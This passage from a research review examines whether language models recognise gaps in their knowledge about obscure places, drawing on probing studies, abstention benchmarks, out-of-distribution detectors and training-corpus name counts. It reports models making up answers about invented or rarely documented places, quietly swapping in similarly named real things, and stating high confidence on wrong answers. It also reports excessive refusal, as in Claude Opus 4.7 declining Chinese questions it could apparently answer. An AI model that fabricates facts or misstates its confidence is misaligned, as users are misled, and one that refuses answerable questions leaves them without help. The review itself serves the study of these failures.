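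Most of the loss comes from a systematic offset between languages. When the team fitted a linear map from one language's vectors to another's, the gap nearly closed. In Qwen2.5-14B, a probe trained on Malay could then identify false premises in Khmer with 88% accuracy, because the Khmer vectors already contained the information in a slightly different position.

All eight versions of the dataset ask about the same facts, so it isolates the effect of language but doesn't test geography. Detecting a false premise also differs from detecting missing knowledge, because a model can reject "When did Google release ChatGPT?" only if it knows who released ChatGPT. A second dataset, with questions about real and invented entities in five of the languages, is more relevant here. Vectors for existing and non-existing entities again separated along a direction that the languages shared. This suggests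 that the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names is not specific to English, though nobody has shown that it holds for local place names in a language with little training text.

### A clear signal and little abstention

A model may contain a readable signal without acting on it. When Xiao and colleagues hinted to chat models that a question might have a false premise, the share of false-premise questions handled correctly rose from 20% to 44% for Qwen2.5-7B in Vietnamese, and from 56% to 73% for the 72-billion-parameter version in Malay. The models evidently had information that they were not using. However, the test included only false-premise questions, so a hint that made the model more likely to reject any premise would also have raised the score. In Khmer the smaller model improved only from 8% to 12%, although a probe could identify the false premises most of the time.

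The contrast is starker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on SelfAware, a 2023 dataset by Yin and others. About 2,340 of its questions are answerable and about 1,030 are not, because they call for predictions, hypotheticals or opinions. A linear probe on the model's vectors separated the two groups with 97.4% balanced accuracy at layer 15 of 32. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each group, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

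| Questions | Answered | Abstained | Share abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |

The model abstained slightly more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. On average, the vectors of the unanswerable questions it answered lay further towards the unanswerable side than those of the questions it declined, so these were not merely borderline cases. The direction that the probe found does not seem to drive abstention in this model.

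The measured size of this gap may not be accurate. Questions about opinions and hypotheticals are phrased differently from trivia questions, so a probe could score highly by detecting the phrasing. A thoughtful reply to a philosophical question also counts as a failure to abstain, although most users would be happy with it. A small model did the labelling, with 15 of its decisions checked by hand. The questions are also unanswerable for everyone, whereas a question about Murut mourning periods has an answer that the model lacks. The probe's 97.4% score is therefore probably too optimistic for thinly covered places. The disconnect between signal and behaviour is the more relevant result, and it agrees with the results from the false-premise hints.

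### Invented names and obscure ones

If recognising a name makes a model less likely to abstain, models should abstain most often on names absent from their training data, and less often on names that appear there only rarely. Several benchmarks can test this prediction from model behaviour alone.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, ran the most direct comparison of nonexistent and obscure items. Alongside a larger benchmark of long conversations, they wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Two groups asked about artworks and research papers that do not exist. Two more used the same templates to ask about real but obscure ones: works by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Because the templates match, the questions differ only in whether the item is real.

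The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items are dangerous because they usually leave some trace in the training data, so a guess has some chance of being right. This explanation fits the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku well. But the models may be recognising that a title such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" sounds invented, rather than detecting an absence of data.

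The remaining three groups, geography, history and science, mixed questions about invented things with questions about extremely obscure ones. One question asks for the official elevation of Mount Everbriar, which does not exist. The experiment's central comparison does not include questions about places.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) appears at first to contradict this. Its 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "Delta Air train crash", recombine pieces of real ones. Jung and Gonen kept only those that never appeared in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. They also collected real terms and names that appeared at most 15 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented items had a correlation of 0.777 with abstention on rare real items, but only 0.306 with abstention on common ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in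 for rare ones in tests.

The two findings are compatible. A correlation shows that the models which abstain most on invented names also abstain most on rare names, but it does not measure whether they abstain equally often on both. If every model abstained exactly half as often on rare names as on invented ones, the correlation would still be 1. Researchers could therefore use invented towns to rank models by caution, but the results would overestimate how often any of the models will decline a question about a real hamlet.

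The wording of a question strongly affects whether a model treats an invented name as real. Jung and Gonen asked about each invented item directly ("Is this a real event?") and also with questions that assume it exists ("Where did it take place?"). The table gives the share of replies about invented names that treated the thing as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
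| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 85% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, almost always doubts an invented name when asked whether it exists, but supplies a location four times out of five when asked where the thing happened. The model has the information it needs to abstain in both cases, but a question that presupposes an answer is apparently enough to override it. Nearly all ordinary questions about places are of this kind. For example, someone who asks which day a village holds its market assumes that the village exists.

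Places are only a small part of this benchmark, sharing a category with creative works that contains 441 of the 62,411 names. The six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full benchmark treated the name as real in 35% of their replies to "where" questions in this category, compared with 29% across all categories. Because the category combines places with creative works, we can't infer anything about places alone from that difference.

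The third benchmark, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to geography. It generates new made-up names for each test run. One part mixes up the names of real species and medicines. Another asks about invented businesses in 90 real cities, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, along with invented events in 90 real countries and a few invented products. A separate task measures how often the same models wrongly refuse questions that Wikipedia answers. The models are from 2024, so the levels are out of date, but the comparison between columns is still useful.

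| Model | Accepts invented businesses, events and products | Accepts invented species and medicines | Refuses answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2% | 11% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 20% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 67% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 66% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 95% | 8% |

Llama 3.1 8B's high refusal rate on invented bookshops does not show that it recognises them as invented, because it also refuses 83% of the questions it could have been expected to answer. GPT-4o's refusals are more informative, because it hardly ever refused an answerable question and still rejected four in five of the invented businesses, events and products. It did much worse on species and medicines, perhaps because a Latin name built from two genuine halves looks exactly like a real one. Jung and Gonen similarly found that models treated invented names as real more often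 when the names looked more plausible, although the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

### An invented town

Suppose a user asks when the town hall was built in a town that doesn't exist. If the mechanism works as described, the name activates the unknown-name direction, the attention heads that retrieve facts retrieve little, and the default refusal stays on. The model then responds that it has no information about the town. This is the easiest case considered here, and models released since 2024 often get it right.

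Models are more likely to fail when the invented name resembles a real one. Jung and Gonen describe silent substitution, in which a model answers about something with a similar name without telling the user. Asked about the invented biological term "deathinducing excitation", for instance, a model may explain the real death-inducing signaling complex. The same could easily happen with a town whose name is one letter away from that of a famous port. Replies that seem cautious can also mislead. Of 64 abstaining replies that Jung and Gonen read closely, 11 contained false information about something related. One reply from Mistral 7B expressed doubt about the "Delta Air train crash" but then described a made-up 2017 collision at Los Angeles airport.

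The signal also can't separate a real village from an invented one when neither name appeared in the training data, as the response to "Anthon" illustrates, and making the model more cautious would not change this. The accurate reply in both cases is "I have no information about a town of that name". The reply "There is no such town" is correct for invented towns but wrong for thousands of real ones, mostly in regions with little text online. Benchmarks built only from invented names give both replies the same score.

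### A familiar district with missing facts

Tenom is a district in the interior of Sabah, known in Malaysia for its coffee. A model's training data may well include enough travel articles and descriptions of coffee farms for it to recognise the name. If a user asks how many primary schools the district has, and the training data didn't include the number, recognising the name can still suppress the refusal and lead the model to make up a figure.

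Lindsey and colleagues documented this failure with a person's name. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not name a paper with confidence. They think the model recognised Karpathy's name, and that this switched off the refusal without any check on whether it could recall his papers.

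The 2024 study provides little evidence about such cases, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded names about which the model got only some of the facts right by their criteria. This made the groups cleaner, but a model usually knows only some of the facts about a real district. Also, in a question like "When was the player LeBron James born?", the network computes the signal at the end of the name, before it reaches the word "born", so the signal at that point can't depend on which fact the user wants. Yet Claude Opus 5 was far more accurate on African politics than on African statistics. The word "Chad" is equally familiar in both kinds of question, so a signal tied to the name would be the same for both.

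Here the model needs a signal about the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues found one candidate in the chat version of an earlier, 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They read the vectors just before the answer begins and searched for directions that separate questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong. The best direction is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is unknown. It predicted wrong answers about films, songs and cities with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance but far from perfect. The model gave all of these wrong answers without refusing, so the signal was present but did not stop it from answering.

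HalluLens contains the only experiment that varies how familiar the place is. Bang and colleagues sorted the cities and countries in their questions into three groups by how often books mention them, and compared how often models accepted invented businesses and events in each group. But they contradict themselves about the result. They report that models accepted the fewest inventions in places of middling frequency, then explain why models refuse less and hallucinate more about those same places. Their explanation, which is the same dangerous middle zone that Fan and colleagues describe, is plausible, but the result as stated can't count as evidence for it. It is still unknown whether a familiar city name makes a model more likely to accept an invented bookshop there.

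### The speed limit, with no country named

A user types only "What is the speed limit on the motorway?" The limit is 70 miles per hour in the United Kingdom and 120 kilometres per hour in Ireland, and the model has learned many such correct answers. Every word of the question is familiar, and it contains no name that could activate an unknown-name direction. The user hasn't said which country they are in, and none of the signals described so far is designed to detect that omission.

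In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured what models do when a question lacks its main referent, the thing it is about. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each with the referent removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered both versions. Because each question is compared with its own altered version, differences in difficulty between questions do not affect the result.

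When the referent was removed, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the questions and answered the rest. The error rate among the answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, its answer changed from right to wrong 97 times and from wrong to right 20 times. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained words like "might" or "I think" about as often as wrong answers to the complete ones, so users could hardly tell from the wording that the model had guessed what they meant.

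The test conditions made guessing more likely. The system prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification, and the three models with adjustable reasoning ran at their lowest setting. The two-thirds rate should therefore be read as specific to those settings, not as a fixed property of language models. The scoring also differs from a test of knowledge. The answer key stayed the same when the referent was removed, so a reply could be true of another chief and still count as wrong. This scoring is right for the motorway question, because 70 miles per hour is a correct limit elsewhere but the wrong answer for someone driving in Ireland.

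Only 19 of the questions came from a geography exam, and the missing referent was not specifically a country. The study shows that models fill in missing referents without saying so, but it does not show which country they would choose. The frequency bias that Chan and colleagues found in comparisons of countries suggests that models would tend to choose the country with the most text about the topic in the language of the question. If so, the guess will suit most users, since the best-documented country often has the most speakers online too. The errors will consistently affect people in countries with less text.

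Naming the country doesn't always solve the problem. A model could recognise the familiar name "Chad" and still state a French speed limit as Chadian. None of these experiments measured how often this happens.

Stating the assumed country in the answer would let users catch a wrong assumption immediately. "In the United Kingdom, 70 miles per hour" is a good reply to an Irish driver, who can see that it does not apply. Sadi and colleagues searched the 471 answers to incomplete questions for a stated assumption or a remark that some context was missing, and found one or the other in 27.

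## Detecting unfamiliar questions from outside the answer

A developer can also detect unfamiliar questions without relying on the model to notice them. A separate program scores each question, and if the score passes a threshold, the system searches or abstains instead of answering directly. When the score measures how much the question differs from the training data, researchers call the method out-of-distribution detection.

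A model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find answers in passages of text, using only questions from a set called SQuAD. It correctly answered 81% of new SQuAD questions, 40 to 48% of the questions in each of four other sets, and 18% in a fifth. A checker that blocked every question from outside SQuAD would have blocked all the correct answers on those five other sets.

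### The probability of the wording

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is. The checker runs a language model over the question, records the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and averages the logarithms:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $m$ is its number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The checker flags questions with high perplexity.

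In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 open-weight models statements about cities, medicines and words. Statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", had the lowest average token probabilities. False statements about real things, such as the claim that Palembang is in the Dominican Republic, had higher probabilities, just below those of true statements. So a low probability seems to be a better sign of an invented name than of a false claim about a real place.

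Perplexity is less useful for predicting errors. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) compared several measures on a 7-billion-parameter model. The probability of the model's answer predicted errors better than any measure they computed from the question, including perplexity.

### Distance from known examples

A second method compares the model's internal vectors. The checker averages the vectors of all the tokens in a question into a single vector $z$. Beforehand, it has done the same for thousands of reference examples and calculated their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the examples vary in each direction. The output is the Mahalanobis distance:

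$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The inverse matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where the reference examples hardly vary. Suppose two uncorrelated directions have variances of 4 and 0.25. A question 2 units from the mean scores $2^2/4 = 1$ if it differs along the first direction and $2^2/0.25 = 16$ if it differs along the second.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) refined this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* by subtracting the distance to a broad background collection of web text. This relative distance is positive when a text is closer to the background than to the reference examples. They tested it on a model they had trained to summarise BBC articles and on an English-to-French translation model. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a random text from a new source scores higher than a random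 text from the familiar one.

| Texts from a new source | Perplexity of the output | Distance of the input | Relative distance of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles (summaries) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Reddit stories (summaries) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Subtitles (translation) | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Legal texts (translation) | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Perplexity was worse than chance on three of these four sources. Relative distance worked well except on the legal texts, which no method flagged as new. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also appeared in the training data, the highest share of any test set. The model translated the legal texts well, so failing to flag them did no harm.

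The team also used the scores to decide when a model should withhold its output. People rated the summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely each score's ranking matched the ratings. Across all sources, the correlation was 0.30 for perplexity and 0.42 for perplexity combined with distance. Among the BBC articles, however, the correlation for the input's relative distance was only 0.015. Relative distance could separate familiar sources from unfamiliar ones, but it did not help find the bad summaries within a familiar source.

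Researchers have since adapted these distances to current models, which have a different architecture. Ren and colleagues used each network's final layers, but *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the middle layers may work better in current models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) averages the vectors of the generated answer and fits the distance separately to each task's training examples. The resulting distance measures how unusual an answer is for the task, so it no longer depends on the question alone.

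Choosing reference examples is harder for a general-purpose chatbot than for a BBC summariser, because the chatbot's training data covers much of the public web and there is no obvious set of "familiar" questions. If a developer used English questions about well-covered countries as the reference set, a question in Malay would probably look distant even if it was about Paris.

### Predicting the model's errors

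A third method trains a small classifier to estimate the probability that the model's answer is right. Kamath and colleagues gave theirs seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the model's answer and the five highest probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one other dataset, each labelled by whether the model had answered correctly.

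They then tested the classifier on an even mixture of SQuAD and a third set that it had never seen. The classifier let the model answer 56% of the questions while keeping 80% of the answers correct. At the same accuracy, the model could answer 48% using its token-probability confidence alone, and 75% with a perfect classifier. Token-probability confidence did worse because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy in the two halves of the mixture. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right on about 80% of SQuAD questions and 45% of the others.

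The classifier relied heavily on the answer probabilities. Without them, the share of questions answered at 80% accuracy fell from 56% to 25%. SAPLMA, a more recent design described in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), instead gives the classifier a vector from one of the model's layers. It resembles the probes for known names and false premises, but its classifier learns to predict errors.

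A classifier trained to predict errors can fail on questions unlike its training examples. The classifier helped most when its second training set resembled the test set, and no other set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. It also did poorly on questions that look ordinary but have no answer in the passage, scoring 54% when always giving the more common verdict would have scored 49%.

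### Why a small town looks like Paris

Questions about thinly covered places often look ordinary too. "When was the town hall in Tenom built?" differs from "When was the town hall in Paris built?" only in the name. If each question has ten scored tokens, one of them the name, and the model finds "Tenom" a hundred times less probable than "Paris", the Tenom question's perplexity is $100^{1/10} \approx 1.6$ times that of the Paris question. A typing error in the Paris question could easily raise its perplexity as much.

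Perplexity also can't show which facts about Tenom a model has learned, because a question about Tenom's coffee could score almost the same as one about its schools.

Mahalanobis distance has a similar weakness, because averaging over tokens dilutes the name's effect. The vectors may well contain a direction that marks unknown names, as Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma models. But the distance formula gives that direction no special weight, so an equally unusual shift in tone or topic would raise the score just as much.

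The legal texts were new material but used familiar words, which probably helped because translation depends largely on words and grammar. A question about Tenom's town hall also consists almost entirely of familiar words, but they don't help a model supply a date it never learned.

An error-predicting classifier has the best chance of the three methods of detecting questions about thinly covered places, because a developer can include such questions in its training examples. The results from Kamath and colleagues suggest that training on questions about rural Nigeria would help it more with questions about Sabah than training on general trivia would. None of these studies tested that, or measured how well any of the three methods detects questions about thinly covered places.

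### Counting names

Since the wording is a poor guide, another approach is to look up how common the names in a question are. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured this by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. They created roughly 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as where a person was born or what a city is the capital of. Models generally answered more accurately when the subject was more popular. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the largest model, a version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

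The link between a place's popularity and a model's accuracy disappeared for questions that ask which country the place is in. Models answered many of these correctly however obscure the place was, probably by guessing from its name. A popularity check would flag an obscure village with a typically Polish name as unfamiliar, even though the model could easily guess the country. Mallen and colleagues therefore set a separate popularity threshold for each kind of question.

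Page views measure what people read, which may differ from what a model saw in training. Where the training data is public, researchers can count the text directly. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each sequence of one to five tokens in a question occurred in their model's 1.3 trillion tokens of training data. For general knowledge questions, the counts predicted correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than chance. Among the simple counts for the question, those for key phrases were often the most useful, presumably because most of the other sequences are ordinary phrasing.

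Adding counts to the model's token-probability confidence helped a simple error predictor a little. Its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of questions. On another, it rose from 59% to 73%, but those results varied a lot between runs, and a plain confidence threshold reached 64%.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks only the names in a question. It counts how often they appear in the 4-trillion-token OLMo-2 corpus and searches Wikipedia if the average count is below 1,000. On questions that require several steps, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model answered 20.1% correctly without search, 23.7% when it always searched once, and 27.6% when the name check decided when to search. This suggests that rare names help identify questions where the model needs help, but the evidence is indirect because the score also depends on what the search finds.

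On questions containing names that appeared at most ten times in the corpus, two rival systems that used the model's own uncertainty did no better than the model without search. Min and colleagues take this to mean that the model has too little signal to detect that it doesn't know very rare names. But those systems did run some searches, so poorly chosen search terms could also explain the result.

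Averaging the counts is risky for questions about places. If "Paris" appears 50 million times and "Tenom" 500 times, the average is about 25 million, so a question comparing the two easily passes the check. Using the lowest count would flag the question as unfamiliar.

### Two common names and a rare fact

Even a check on the lowest name count can't detect a question in which both names are common but the fact connecting them is rare. For example, "How many Brazilians live in Luxembourg?" passes any reasonable check on single names because Brazil appears 67 million times in the OLMo-2 corpus and Luxembourg appears 6.8 million times.

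Min and colleagues have a second check, which they apply to each sentence of the model's answer. It counts how often two names occur within the same stretch of 1,000 tokens and triggers a search if they never do. Adding this check raised the share of correct answers from 27.6% to 32.7%, so it helped more than the check on single names. But it would probably not help with Brazil and Luxembourg. The corpus contains about 4 billion stretches of that length. If the mentions were scattered at random, the number of stretches containing both names would be roughly

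$$\frac{67{,}000{,}000 \times 6{,}800{,}000}{4{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 114{,}000$$

Mentions cluster within documents, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, many of the shared passages would be lists of countries, football results or shipping rates, and the corpus might contain no sentences about Brazilian residents. For two villages with 1,000 mentions each, the same calculation gives 0.00025, so even one shared passage would suggest a real connection. A positive pair count is therefore much weaker evidence of a connection for common names than for rare ones.

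Two common names should appear together by chance alone, so a count of zero is more informative for them than for rare names. For this reason, Min and colleagues treat a count of zero as a warning but don't take a positive count to show that the claim is right. They count how often two names appear together and ignore the relation between them, because a relation can be worded in too many ways. They leave numerical claims, such as the number of Brazilians, to future work.

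*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tests a case of this kind with 11,103 pairs of twin towns, in which each town had at least 100,000 mentions in an open training corpus. When asked whether the towns were twinned, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model said yes for only 23% of the pairs, even with up to 36 combinations of alternative names tried for each. When asked to label the same facts as true or false, it labelled 45% true. All the pairs were real, so these figures depend partly on how readily a model says yes. Llama 3.1 8B said yes to 93%, which may reflect a tendency to agree more than any knowledge of twin towns.

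The order of the names also affects the model's answers. When one town was common and the other had fewer than 1,000 mentions, the OLMo-2 model confirmed 17.6% of pairs with the common town first and 11.0% with the rare town first. A pair count is the same in both orders, so it would not reflect this difference.

### When the training data is closed

When a model's training data is private, outsiders have to count names in some other corpus. Min and colleagues used the OLMo-2 corpus for several such models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-chat. They argue that large training corpora overlap heavily, because most draw on Wikipedia, books and the same web crawls. On one set of questions, GPT-5-chat answered 50.1% correctly without search and 59.7% with their system. The best alternative they tested reached 51.0%.

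This is reasonable for their questions, which are about subjects on Wikipedia. The overlap could be much smaller for a district newspaper in Sabah, which one developer may have collected and another missed. A substitute corpus could then give the wrong count for the places where a warning matters most.

Counts from a structured database are a weaker substitute for counts from the training corpus. He et al. compared how often names occur in Wikidata and in their training corpus, and found a correlation of only 0.29 on a logarithmic scale.

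### Spellings, shared names and scripts

A program that counts exact spellings can miss mentions of a place. In an example from Min and colleagues, "NYC" and "New York City", if the corpus links a person to one form and the model writes the other, the pair count may be zero even though the fact is well documented. They accept such false alarms because an unnecessary search takes only a little time. If the system abstained instead, each false alarm would leave the user without an answer, and this would probably happen most often with places that have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.

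He and colleagues reduce this problem by adding up the counts for all of a place's known names. But adding names makes it more likely that one of them also belongs to something else. "Lima" is both the capital of Peru and a city in Ohio, so a plain count for the Ohio city includes every mention of the capital. "Chad" is both a country and a man's first name. Shared names inflate the counts of obscure places, so the checker fails to flag some questions it should. Shared names may also confuse models. Dies and colleagues found that ambiguous names like Lima recurred among the true statements that models stopped accepting after reading a list of claims about unfamiliar things.

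Names in local scripts are often missing from the counts. He and colleagues kept only names written in unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation, so they would not have counted a Cambodian village's name in Khmer script. Such a count can't measure how much local-language text there is about a place, so it could flag a village as unfamiliar because few people have written about it in English, even if the model has learned a lot about it from Khmer text.

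## Whether models answer confidently anyway

If no outside checker screens the questions, avoiding wrong answers depends on the model abstaining when it doesn't know. *MSQA* helps show whether models do this because it counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Chen and colleagues had native speakers write the questions from local material such as dictionaries, government sites, folklore pages and regional forums. Each question has one short answer that was established by the end of 2023, so recent models had a chance to learn it. A search found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so most of the set is probably region-embedded knowledge. Every model answered every question five times, in free text and in the question's own language.

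### How often models guess

The guess rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than abstaining, among those it did not get right. It ranges from 0% for a model that abstains whenever it doesn't know to 100% for one that never abstains. The table gives guess rates calculated from the published results, along with selective risk, the error rate among attempted questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate | Selective risk |
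|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 92% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 96% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4% | 48.0% | 1.6% | 97% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 66% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen3-Next | 24.9% | 64.9% | 10.1% | 87% | 72% |

Apart from the two Claude models, all 21 had guess rates between 86% and 97%. Less accurate models did not abstain much more often. Qwen3-Next, for example, gave the right answer only a quarter of the time but attempted nine questions in ten.

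Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the replies, including its own. People checked 600 of its verdicts and agreed with 98%, but only on whether a reply contained the right answer. The guess rate also depends on how Gemini sorted the remaining replies into wrong answers and abstentions, and Chen and colleagues report no human check of that step. Sorting errors could shift a rate by a few points, but they could hardly explain the difference between 96% and 36%.

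Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the share of abstentions rose by 21 points, while right answers fell by 8.6 points and wrong answers by 12.4. Opus 4.6 was right on 58.5% of the questions it attempted. If Opus 4.7 knew the same things and had withheld those answers at random, it would have lost about 12 points of right answers and 9 of wrong ones. On that assumption, the added abstentions replaced wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but they still replaced about two right answers for every three wrong ones.

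The benchmark's main score gives little credit for this. If $C$ is the share of questions a model got right and $A$ the share on which it abstained, the score works out as

$$S = \frac{2C}{2 - A}$$

Opus 4.7 gave fewer wrong answers than any other model, but it ranks seventh. An extra guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Opus 4.7 scored 49, so any guess with a better than one-in-four chance of being right would raise its score.

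### Abstaining in the wrong language

Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 on the Chinese questions, 16.9 on the Thai and 30.8 on the Russian, while its predecessor scored 43.9, 51.0 and 59.0. Chen and colleagues read the Chinese and Thai results as a collapse in cultural coverage. They don't publish abstentions by language, but their other figures show that abstention explains much of the Chinese result.

Rearranging the formula gives $C = S(1 - A/2)$ for each language. If Opus 4.7 had abstained on 38.8% of the questions in every language, its scores would imply 36.4% correct answers overall, but the reported figure is 39.5%. The model must therefore have tended to abstain more in languages where it scored low than in languages where it scored high. Even if it abstained as often as the scores allow in Thai, Russian, Malay and Japanese, it must still have abstained on more than half of the Chinese questions.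 For Thai, the same calculation shows only that it abstained on at least about a quarter of the questions.

Opus 4.7 got only 6 to 8% of the Chinese questions right, while Opus 4.6 got at least 28%. The newer model probably didn't lose that much information about China, since its scores rose in Korean, Portuguese and Indonesian. It seems to have declined many Chinese questions that it could have answered. A technical fault in those runs could also explain the drop, for example if empty replies counted as abstentions.

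Either way, the abstentions don't follow coverage. Chinese is one of the best-documented languages in the world, and far less text exists in Indonesian, where Opus 4.7 scored 61.3. Opus 4.7's guess rate of 36% is by far the lowest in the study, but a low guess rate alone can't show that a model recognises what it doesn't know. A model could also lower its guess rate by declining every question in one language and guessing at everything else.

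### How sure the models were

A wrong answer is less harmful if it comes with a warning, but the guess rate counts a hedged answer the same as any other attempt. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues also measured the models' stated confidence. For most of the models, only 20 to 50% of the answers given with a stated confidence above 90% were right.

The calibration errors were 34 points for GPT-5.2 at its high setting, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 for Doubao-2.0-lite, 59 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68 for Qwen3-Next. GPT-5.2's calibration, which Chen and colleagues call reasonable, is reasonable only compared with the others. A model that claimed 80% confidence throughout and was right 46% of the time would have an error of 34 points, and a user could not safely act on its stated confidence.

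Combining the confidence figures with the accuracy figures in the table above would be a mistake, because Gemini's accuracy was probably lower in the confidence experiment than the 67.9% it scored in the main test. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so if Gemini was overconfident throughout, its calibration error at 67.9% accuracy could be at most 32 points, but the reported error is 39. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored lower in the web search experiment (18.5%) than in the main test (39.0%). The side experiments may have used harder questions or stricter grading, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

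The prompt may also have raised the models' stated confidence, but nobody tested a neutral version. The original prompt told each model that it was a "multilingual cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge" and then instructed it not to overstate what it knew.

Stated confidence was high even though the answers were often unstable. Chen and colleagues drew up to 32 answers to each question and compared two scores, one that counts a question as right if any answer is right and one that counts it as right only if all of them are. The gap between the scores was wide, which means that on many questions a model sometimes gave the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. Agreement confidence would be lower on those questions, so it might help identify unreliable answers where stated confidence does not. The experiment did not test whether agreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

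### Whether the questions exaggerate the problem

While building the benchmark, Chen and colleagues ran the draft questions five times each through GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and a Doubao model. If the models got a question right in more than three runs, reviewers looked at it again and could revise it, replace it or move it to another difficulty level. Question writers could also try their drafts on commercial models before submitting them. Both practices favour questions that models get wrong, which can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

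A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence gets 90 of them right. If reviewers replace half of the questions it got right and keep the ones it got wrong, 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones remain from the original set. Accuracy at 90% confidence drops to 82%, although the model hasn't changed. To bring accuracy down to 50%, the reviewers would have to remove 80 of the 90 questions it got right.

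Filtering that severe is unlikely, because the finished benchmark still has an easy tier and Gemini 3.1 Pro answers two thirds of the questions correctly. Qwen3-Next, which has the worst calibration error, was not one of the three models used for filtering. The filter probably inflates the errors of the GPT, DeepSeek and Doubao models more than those of the others, but the paper doesn't report how many questions the filter changed, so readers can't correct for this.

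Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect. One of the paper's examples of a model error is a question about when Brazil became part of a united kingdom with Portugal, and the printed reference answer is 1916. The right answer is 1815. If the benchmark contains the wrong date, it counts a model that confidently answers "1815" as overconfident. The date may only be a misprint in the paper, and one example doesn't show how common such errors are. Even if a fifth of the answers were faulty, as reviewers found for the hardest questions in *CARTE*, that could not explain an accuracy of 20 to 50% at over 90% confidence.

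So the models were probably badly overconfident on these questions, though by less than the published figures suggest. The figures also don't show whether the models were more overconfident about unfamiliar cultures than familiar ones. Chen and colleagues write that some models keep a confident style however familiar the culture is, but they publish calibration only for the whole benchmark, so a model might have been just as overconfident about English pottery marks as about Murut gongs.

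### Confidence in regional Chinese

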